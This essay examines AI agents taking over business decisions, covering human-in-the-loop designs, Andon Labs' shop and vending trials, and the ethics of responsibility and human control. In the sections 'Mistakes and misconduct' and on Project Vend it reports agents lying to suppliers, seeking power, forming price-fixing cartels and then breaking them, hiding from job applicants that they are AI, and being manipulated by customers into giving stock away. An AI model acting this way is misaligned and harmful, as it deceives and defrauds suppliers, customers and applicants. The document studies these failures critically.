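# Removing people from business decisions: ethical, legal and social limits, and when to restore human control

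## What does it mean to take people out of business decisions?

Businesses have automated work for two centuries, first with machines and later with software, while people kept most of the decisions. AI agents can now take over some of those decisions. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as sending payments or signing contracts, without instruction for each step. Experts don't agree on a single definition, but according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), agents usually plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

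Removing people from business decisions means letting AI agents make decisions that an employee, a manager or a director used to make. Companies usually do this piece by piece. Agents now set prices, pay suppliers and help to hire staff, and in a few experiments they manage whole businesses. According to Deloitte's 2026 report on AI in companies, cited by TechTarget, 74% of companies plan to deploy agents.

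### The steps of a decision

A purchase has at least six steps, and a business can automate each one separately. One example is a retailer that needs to buy electric heaters for its shops before winter.

- Setting the goal: someone decides that the shops must not run out of heaters before February, and fixes a budget.
- Gathering facts: someone looks up the stock in the warehouse, forecasts sales and collects quotes from suppliers.
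- Proposing: someone picks one supplier and drafts an order for 2,000 heaters at $20 each, $40,000 in all.
- Approving: someone with the authority to spend $40,000 agrees.
- Carrying out: someone signs the contract and sends the payment.
- Reviewing: someone checks later whether the heaters arrived, sold and were worth the price.

Engineers have long divided up automation in a similar way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) describes how Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale across four functions. Roughly, these are taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated in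 one function and hardly automated in another, a difference that a single score would hide.

Companies already split decisions like this. At Bank of Singapore, according to an IMDA case study, AI agents read a client's tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where the client's wealth came from. Staff validate the memo and make every decision based on it.

Dayos, a business software company, divides up its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts once the employee who asked has confirmed the fix. No engineer approves anything, but a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30% the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off on the repair. The agent does not touch the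 last 10%, which includes security changes. (This is the company's own account of its system.)

People can also stop taking part in a step while their job titles stay the same. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' handling of personal data, considers an employee who accepts a system's output mainly because a system produced it. In effect, that decision is automated. A purchasing manager who clicks "approve" on every order without reading it is no longer deciding which orders to approve, even if the company's procedures assign the manager that decision.

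### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field describe the human role with the image of a loop. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, use that phrase for any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making at strategic points. That is a wide meaning. It covers a manager who must sign each order and also one who may glance at a screen now and then, and these two people have very different power to prevent a mistake. Three narrower terms keep them apart:

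- Human in the loop: a person must approve a decision before it takes effect.
- Human on the loop: the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: no person approves or watches individual decisions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides human involvement more finely, by what the user of an agent can do. An operator directs all the work. A collaborator shares it and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs, but can intervene only with an emergency switch that shuts everything off. This is the weakest form of being on the loop, and an observer is out of the loop if nobody reads the logs.

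Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A company can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, and it can let a crude one run unattended on a simple job. If that is right, as it seems to be, then showing that an agent is good at buying heaters does not settle whether a person should approve the order. Autonomy also does not determine how much an agent can do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator is highly autonomous but can do little harm.

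The three terms describe decisions better than they describe agents. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. If the retailer sets that amount at $25,000, a person is in the loop when the agent places a $40,000 order and out of the loop when the same agent places a $4,000 one.

### One order under three arrangements

Suppose now that the retailer's agent works from a stock figure of 200 heaters when the warehouse holds 2,100. It chooses a supplier and prepares a $40,000 order that the retailer does not need. IMDA warns of this kind of error, in which an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps rely on it.

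With a human in the loop, the draft order goes to the purchasing manager and binds nobody until she approves it. She can refuse it, but she may not. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. Here, the manager needs to see the stock figure, be free to say no, and have ten minutes to telephone the warehouse.

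With a human on the loop, the agent signs and the manager watches a list of its actions. Much then depends on whether the agent waits before it signs. If it holds each order for two hours, she can cancel this one at no cost. If it signs at once, the supplier may have a binding contract before she has read about it. She can still block the payment, but the retailer might then be in breach. IMDA counts entering into a contract among the actions that a business cannot easily reverse. Watching therefore works better for actions like changing a shelf price, which the manager can undo in a minute, than for signing a contract.

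With no human approving the order, the last good chance to stop it came weeks earlier, when somebody decided what the agent could do. A $25,000 spending cap in the payment software would have blocked it, as would a rule against ordering goods without a fresh stock count. Once the order was signed, people could only discover the error, probably when a lorry arrived at a full warehouse.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
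|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Whoever gave the agent the job, by withholding it or capping the spending | The same person | The same person |
| Gathering facts | The manager, if she checks the stock figure | The manager, if her screen shows the figure | Nobody, unless software compares the figure with another record |
| Proposing | The manager, who receives the draft | The manager, if the agent posts its plan before acting | Nobody |
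| Approving | The manager, by refusing | The manager, but only during a waiting period | Nobody; a spending cap could block the order |
| Carrying out | The manager, until the contract is signed | The manager can block the payment, perhaps in breach of contract | The supplier, by declining the order |
| Reviewing | Too late for this order; staff can negotiate a return and correct the records | The same | The same, if anyone reviews at all |

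### From automated tasks to a fully automated firm

The same distinctions apply to whole companies. In a firm with automated tasks, software does particular jobs and managers run the business. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) gives the example of the airline Ryanair, where algorithms adjust ticket prices in real time while managers decide where to expand and how to respond to a price war.

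In a firm with automated management, agents also make the routine decisions that managers used to make, such as which supplier to use or how to divide a budget, while people set the goals and deal with exceptions. This is close to what Bohnsack and de Wet call an autonomous business model, in which people keep only high-level strategic oversight. Their main real-world example is Swan AI, an Israeli start-up with three founders. In March 2025 its chief executive announced that it aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue with more than twenty agents and no new hires. The company's sales agents have a limited job. They find potential customers for client firms, write to them and book a meeting, where a human salesperson takes over. Andon Market, a shop that an AI agent manages, is a wider trial of the idea.

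In a fully automated firm, AI agents make all the operating and management decisions, even if people own it. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, imagines a trading organisation that buys large stakes in a dozen companies in one morning and trades illegally on what it learns, while its owners stay anonymous. He argues that regulators need to identify who made a decision, hold that person to account and do so within a jurisdiction, and that such an organisation would prevent all three. Much of the difficulty in this scenario comes from the owners' anonymity. If a fully automated firm had named owners and a registered office, regulators would still have somebody to pursue. Lawmakers have begun to consider a legal form for such firms. A Delaware draft bill of June 2026 would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an agent.

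*Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This may well be true of agents that need no person for anything. But it is a poor guide to individual decisions, because an agent that resets a password without an engineer has already taken over that decision.

### The people and the legal terms

A company's owners hold its shares and have a claim on its profits, but in most large companies they do not run it. Directors sit on the board, which oversees the company and makes its most important decisions. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run it from day to day. In a small business, one person can be owner, director and officer.

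AI adds two more parties. The deployer is the business that uses the agent, here the retailer, and the developer built the model inside it. There are often other companies between them. IMDA separately lists providers of the platform, the tools and the finished application, and notes that one organisation can fill several of these roles.

Four terms describe who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose the retailer sells the heaters, and one overheats and burns down a customer's kitchen.

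Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone. The customer might argue that a careful retailer would have checked the supplier's safety certificates. Under strict liability, the customer doesn't have to show carelessness. Many legal systems apply it to the maker of a defective product, and some apply it to the seller too. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for something an employee did on the job. If the purchasing manager ignored a safety warning, the customer can claim from the retailer. Limited liability protects the owners' other assets, such as their houses. If the retailer owes $3 million and has only $1 million, the owners normally lose only what they invested, and part of the customer's loss goes unpaid.

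If an agent chose the supplier by itself, there may be no careless employee whose fault the customer can attribute to the company. Artzt and deVadoss point out that rules on authority, negligence and consent assume human conduct, and that a company normally explains an event by naming the person who approved it. They propose that the law develop so that courts ask who delegated the authority to the agent, which would lead back to whoever let it sign $40,000 orders.

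### Why firms do it anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason to take people out of business decisions. In 2025, Shopify's chief executive told staff to ask whether AI could do a job before they opened a new position. Savings on wages are harder to document than the announcements suggest. For instance, the $121,000 a year that Dayos reports saving with its IT agent came from software licences.

Speed and volume matter at least as much. Bohnsack and de Wet suggest that an autonomous system could test 100 small price changes an hour, and Swan AI's agents can write to thousands of prospects in parallel. Requiring a person to approve each message would cancel most of the benefit, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Firms also want consistency. Bank of Singapore gave it as one aim of its memo-drafting system, because two employees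 with the same documents may write quite different memos. Feng and colleagues also allow that users could make results worse by introducing errors when the information is too complex for them to follow.

Each of these advantages has a matching risk. An agent that acts in seconds can do damage before anyone notices, and one that applies the same rule everywhere will repeat a bad rule everywhere. A business that wants the savings therefore has to decide which decisions to keep with people even when an agent is cheaper and faster. Somebody also has to answer for the agent's choices, and the deployer, the developer, the directors and the supervising manager will tend to blame one another. To restore human control, the retailer could require a person to step in when an order passes $25,000 or a stock figure changes tenfold overnight, but it will also need an employee who still knows how to buy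 heaters.

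## How well do AI agents run a business on their own?

AI agents can now do most of the jobs involved in running a small shop, including ordering stock, setting prices and interviewing staff. There is much less evidence that they can run the whole shop at a profit without people correcting them. Most of it comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI models in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, and publishes what goes wrong. Researchers can repeat a simulation many times under the same conditions, but no real money is lost, whereas a real shop involves an actual landlord and customers but provides only a single case.

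### A simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, some deliveries arrive late or never, and some customers want refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

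The test is unusually long. A slide from a talk by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, lists it at 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer (AI Engineer, 2026). In a longer test, an early mistake, like the heater retailer's wrong stock figure, can distort many later orders.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. In February, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By late July a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, led with $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, so Opus 5 earned about 18% of what a skilled person might, though the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

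### Vending machines in real offices

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could request items over Slack, an office messaging service. People at Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked. The sales show that the agents could trade, but not whether they made a profit.

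Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, is the best-known of these trials. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) summarises both phases. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom and lost money. Staff talked it into selling novelty tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

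For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent a newer model, software for keeping customer records, inventory tools and a way to send payment links. The business expanded to San Francisco, New York and London. Revenue improved and the business had far fewer loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impersonators.

This is the best evidence so far that an agent's trading can improve a lot quickly. Anthropic changed the model and the tools at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. A business that bought the better model without the inventory software might see much less improvement.

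An agent's naivety can be expensive. Anthropic and Andon Labs put another machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people there soon manipulated the agent. Reporters got it to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Journalists who know they are dealing with an AI and want a good story are probably more persistent than ordinary customers, but a professional fraudster would be at least as persistent and would keep the method secret.

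### Andon Market

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a much larger trial. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Accounts differ on which of Anthropic's Claude models Luna runs on, perhaps because the founders planned from the start to switch to newer models when they came out, as they explained in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

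Andon Labs credited Luna with choosing the shop's concept, setting prices, finding stock, hiring staff and commissioning a mural in its launch post, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints, games and branded goods. Luna watches it through security cameras and works by email and telephone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to consult a "Board" at Andon Labs when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. However, an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. Luna also told Sherwood News that "the store's success or failure is on me", but Andon Labs signed the lease.

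People do a good deal to keep the shop open and lawful. Andon Labs obtained the permits and is the legal employer of everyone who works there. According to Fortune (2026), the company guarantees their pay so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing a Bloomberg article, reports that people sort out the worker's pay when Luna cancels a shift. Luna also scheduled too few staff for busy weekends at first, and changed the plan after a discussion with the team.

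The shop's first results showed a loss of about $13,000, according to the same article, which puts the rent at $7,500 a month. Rent alone accounts for half of the roughly $500 a day that Luna calculated it needed to earn to break even. Over three years, the rent comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's starting budget. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop still had not made a profit in August, according to The Next Web. In September, Slashdot relayed a report from the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers during a visit and was losing money fast.

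These losses are hard to interpret because nobody gave a human manager the same lease and $100,000 for comparison. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs never expected this one to be profitable. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), an article on the local news site SFist, also calls the shop a marketing tool for the start-up behind it. Publicity brings in visitors a normal gift shop would never see, many of whom come to look at the AI.

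Luna's individual mistakes are more informative, because a competent shopkeeper would rarely make them. The Next Web lists several. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something at the shop in June. Customers order by talking to Luna by telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee there to take a payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

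Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In both businesses, the workers the agent manages can act as a check on it, although reviewing its decisions is not part of their job. A firm that also automated the workers' jobs would lose that check.

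### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that the AI agent Luna had fired an employee, the first time, as far as the company knew, that an AI boss had done so. A co-worker confirmed the firing in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*. In its post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", although many headlines suggested that the agent had acted by itself.

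The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. Under the employee handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But Luna's memory then no longer included the handbook. Agents like this usually keep long-term information in saved notes, which are useful only if the agent looks them up. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no action under the worker's contract. According to TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

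Barmann describes two other problems. Luna approved a snack run on the company card, then tried to cancel it. On another trip, Luna told the worker to stop because nobody else was in the shop.

The dismissal itself happened in four steps:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
2. Luna suggested a formal warning, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
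3. After further guidance from the company, Luna recommended dismissal.
4. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

People therefore started the process, responded to the first proposal and approved the second, so the humans in the loop did more than approve the decision. How far the choice was Luna's depends on what the "further guidance" was. Pointing out that the handbook allowed dismissal would leave the choice with Luna, but hinting that a warning was too mild would come close to making the choice for it. Andon Labs has said that it steps in only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Here it stepped in because the agent was managing badly, a much wider ground for intervention.

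Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna was then too quick to find a replacement, in Andon Labs' view, and recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Ynetnews quotes staff members who called being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

*AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, links the dismissal to the shop's financial losses in its title. The shop was already losing money months earlier, so the dismissal cannot have caused those losses.

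This was also an easy case, because the worker was late for nearly three-quarters of the shifts and a written rule set the consequence. It doesn't show how Luna would treat an employee who was late because of an illness or a sick child. A single dismissal also can't show how often an agent would fire the wrong person, or whether a review like Andon Labs' would satisfy laws on automated dismissal.

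### Mistakes and misconduct

The toilet seat covers and the lost handbook are failures of competence, in which Luna was trying to do what its owners wanted but did it badly. Better models, or better tools for memory and stock control, may well fix such failures, and the second phase of Project Vend suggests that they can. A failure of conduct occurs when an agent does something dishonest or unlawful because it helps achieve its goal. Greater capability will not necessarily fix that, since a more capable agent may just be better at lying.

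Among cases of AI agents running real businesses, Luna's hiring interviews come closest to misconduct. Luna phoned applicants, sometimes offering a job after a call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always disclose that it was an AI. According to The Next Web, Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Better memory would not change its reasoning that staying silent would help it recruit.

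The stronger evidence of misconduct comes from simulations. Andon Labs writes in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that three earlier Anthropic models had behaved deceptively and sought power while trying to maximise their money. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, tried to get a better price by falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor was "quoting lower".

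Some agents also fix prices by agreeing with competitors on what to charge, which most countries forbid companies to do. In a July 2026 competition, three agents ran machines at the same location and could email each other. Each knew that the others were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. That would have given each of them at least 65 cents a bottle. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 to try to take their customers.

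According to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure matches its score when playing alone. Shortly before these reports, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The announcement and the reports could both be true, since a model that seldom lies can still agree to keep prices high. Economists have raised similar worries about much simpler pricing algorithms.

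Profit-seeking may not make agents dishonest, although some results suggest that it does. Andon Labs found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, which also earned less than earlier models. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so has an obvious interest, although he was citing Andon Labs' results. If he described them correctly, an agent can compete honestly and still win. An agent's honesty probably depends on how developers train the model as well as on the goal that a business gives it. Petersson worries about the direction of that training, and told the magazine Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless" in following goals.

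The number of runs is also small. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 did send about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them were about coordination, which makes a real difference more plausible. Even if a model behaves honestly in all five runs of the standard test, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as 45% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

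Vending-Bench also differs from a real business in that it scores only money and no real supplier will sue. A lie that lowers a supplier's price therefore raises the score. The results show what some models will do when misconduct is profitable and penalties are weak or absent, but not how often the same models would fix prices in a real shop if they were told to obey the law and a manager read their emails.

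### What a large company reports

Large companies have much more to automate than a shop does, and some measure how much they have automated. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on August data, up from under 1% in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, so none of the 26% was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to want an outside check.

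Even so, the rise is large, and the work is much harder than ordering candles. But it happened at a company whose staff know the models unusually well and can often recognise a bad result. A retailer's purchasing manager may not have that advantage. The equivalent figure for the retailer would be the share of its orders that an agent takes from forecast to delivery under the manager's supervision. Even if that share were high, the retailer would not know how many of those orders the agent would get right without supervision.

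## What moral reasons are there for keeping a person in the decision?

A business can have moral reasons to keep a person in a decision even when an AI agent would decide just as well. Most human managers would probably have agreed with Luna's recommendation to dismiss the Andon Market worker who was late for most shifts, but many people still feel that a person should make that kind of decision. Some arguments for this require only that a named person chose to use the agent and set its limits, while others require someone to hear each case.

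### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning machine will do in use.
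3. So when such a machine does harm that nobody could have predicted, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

With an ordinary machine, responsibility can be assigned using the operating manual. The manual lists what the machine will do, so anyone who follows it has control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility for a machine that learns cannot be assigned this way. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The lift had changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen the result. Some such errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error.

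Most of today's agents run on models whose training has finished, so they learn less in use than this lift does. But nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its internal numbers, and an agent's behaviour also depends on the emails it receives and the notes it has saved. The second premise therefore still holds for an agent's exact behaviour.

The first premise is easier to doubt, because whoever chose to deploy the agent may already be responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. They cannot predict how the coin will land, but they must answer for the outcome because they chose to rely on chance. Matthias himself accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

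The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to this reply in 2007, when writing about autonomous weapons. He wrote that if we blame the officer who ordered a weapon's use, we must sometimes hold that officer "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

The strength of this objection depends on what the deployer had reason to expect. We blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, although the driver could not have known which child would step out. Similarly, a retailer that lets an agent negotiate with suppliers could hardly claim to be surprised if the agent lied, because Andon Labs has published reports of agents that lied and fixed prices. The gap is therefore probably smaller than Matthias thought, and it should shrink as people publish more about how agents fail. We may have to accept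 that nobody is to blame for harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, as we already do with some accidents.

### The wish to punish

People may want to punish someone even when nobody deserves blame. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. Robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent. People will then look for someone to punish and find no suitable candidate, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. Money does not close this gap, as the 2008 financial crisis showed when the public wanted individual bankers to suffer and fines on the banks were not enough.

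One proposal is to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who are held responsible for their troops' actions. Danaher accepts that this might work, since managers would know the rule in advance and take more care, but he sees three problems. The rule can be unfair, as when the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. It could also discourage useful inventions, such as safer cars. Finally, a loose network of developers may have no senior managers to punish. The last problem hardly affects a retailer with a board of directors, but it would affect the automated trading organisation with anonymous owners that Benedict imagines.

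The wish to punish someone is a weak reason to keep a person in a decision. Danaher does not object to autonomous robots. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against trusting the intuitions that produce the retribution gap. A firm could also satisfy the wish in a bad way, by employing a clerk to approve the agent's decisions and take the punishment, which is a kind of scapegoating Danaher warns about.

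### Meaningful human control and a refused loan

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of control for weapons, but they believe that control matters wherever basic rights are at stake, including freedom and privacy. Applied to business, their argument goes like this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a system does only if they have meaningful control over it.
2. Meaningful control has two necessary conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its behaviour must lead back to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).
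3. So a business should let a system make serious decisions only if it satisfies both conditions.

Suppose a baker asks her bank for $15,000 to buy a delivery van, and the bank's agent refuses. Her account shows four months without income last year. She had closed the bakery to look after her dying father, and it has made a profit every month since it reopened.

The bank refuses people because they are unlikely to repay. To test for tracking, we ask what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. It should refuse the baker if she is a bad risk and approve her if she is a good one. An agent that refuses everyone with a gap in their income fails the second part of this test, because it responds to the gap without considering what caused it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was checking for snow in the background.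 It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The bank's agent could look accurate in the same way, because many gaps in income do signal difficulty repaying.

No lender predicts repayment perfectly, so it helps that *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. The bank would have to decide how many good applicants it is willing to turn away, and that choice is moral as well as commercial.

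Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The bank's engineers may know that the agent misreads gaps in income, but assume that loan officers will catch the mistakes. The loan officers may know that applicants will blame them, but assume that the agent understands small businesses. Nobody both understands the agent's flaws and feels responsible for its decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and count it as a responsibility gap. This also limits the reply that the deployer is already responsible, since a commander or a bank manager may not understand the system well enough to control it.

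A bank could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving individual loans, while adding a loan officer who clicks "confirm" would satisfy neither. The bank could also make the agent's job easier, for instance by having it decide on salaried applicants and pass everyone who is self-employed to an officer. So this argument mainly supports careful design and training, and supports a human in the loop only where the agent can't track the reasons that matter.

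The account doesn't specify whose reasons count. The bank wants profit, the baker wants someone to consider her circumstances, and legislators want lenders not to discriminate. The account also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as its authors acknowledge. If executives told the agent to refuse everybody from a poor neighbourhood, and it did so reliably, they would be in control of it and clearly to blame.

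### A claim to another person's judgement

Some people would object to the baker's refusal even if the agent tracked every relevant reason and a responsible executive understood it perfectly. They think she has a claim to judgement by another person. The argument can be put this way:

1. When a decision could seriously damage someone's life, respect for that person requires the decider to hear their reasons and to be able to show mercy.
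2. Only someone who understands what the decision will mean for that person can do this.
3. AI agents do not have this understanding.
4. So people have a claim to a human decision when the stakes for them are high.

The best-known version of this argument again comes from the debate about weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view, defended by the Holy See and others, that it is wrong to let a machine, however advanced, control a person's life or death. A loan refusal is much less serious. The argument is stronger for a dismissal, which can lead to someone losing their home, than for a late fee.

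The third premise is hard to settle. An agent can read the baker's explanation and change its decision, so in one sense it can respond to reasons. But a bank cannot determine whether the agent understands her grief, which is a question about machine minds. Outward behaviour can be misleading. Luna's slowness to act against the late worker could pass for patience, but mercy requires knowing the rule and having a reason to depart from it, and Luna had lost track of its own handbook.

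The first premise is too broad if it covers every human decision. Banks had rigid lending rules long before they had AI, and a call-centre worker who reads a refusal off a screen can't show mercy either. A claim to a human decision is therefore worth something only if the person deciding has discretion. Mercy can also make decisions less fair. A loan officer who once nursed a parent may make an exception for the baker but not for a man whose bakery closed because he was in prison.

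Still, it seems reasonable that someone about to lose a job should be able to explain themselves to a person who can change the outcome. A person does not always have to make the first decision. For a loan, a prompt appeal to an officer with real discretion might be enough, because the bank can still lend the money a week later. An appeal probably isn't enough for a dismissal, since the worker may lose wages and standing before anyone listens. A claim also differs from a rule because its holder can give it up. The baker, for example, might prefer an instant answer from software to telling a stranger about her father.

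### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in the decision can also harm that person. A human operator may have little control over an automated system but still take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her view, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation while harming the operator.

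One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and plant managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. A few days later, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

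Elish argues that blame should follow control, but that token overseers attract the blame despite having little control because they are closest to the accident. It is therefore unfair to make someone an overseer without giving them the power to do the job. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes how easily this happens, since operators often have little information or time and tend to accept whatever the system proposes.

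It could happen in an office too. If the heater retailer's purchasing manager has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. When the unnecessary $40,000 order arrives, the records will show that she approved it, but probably not that she had no time to call the warehouse.

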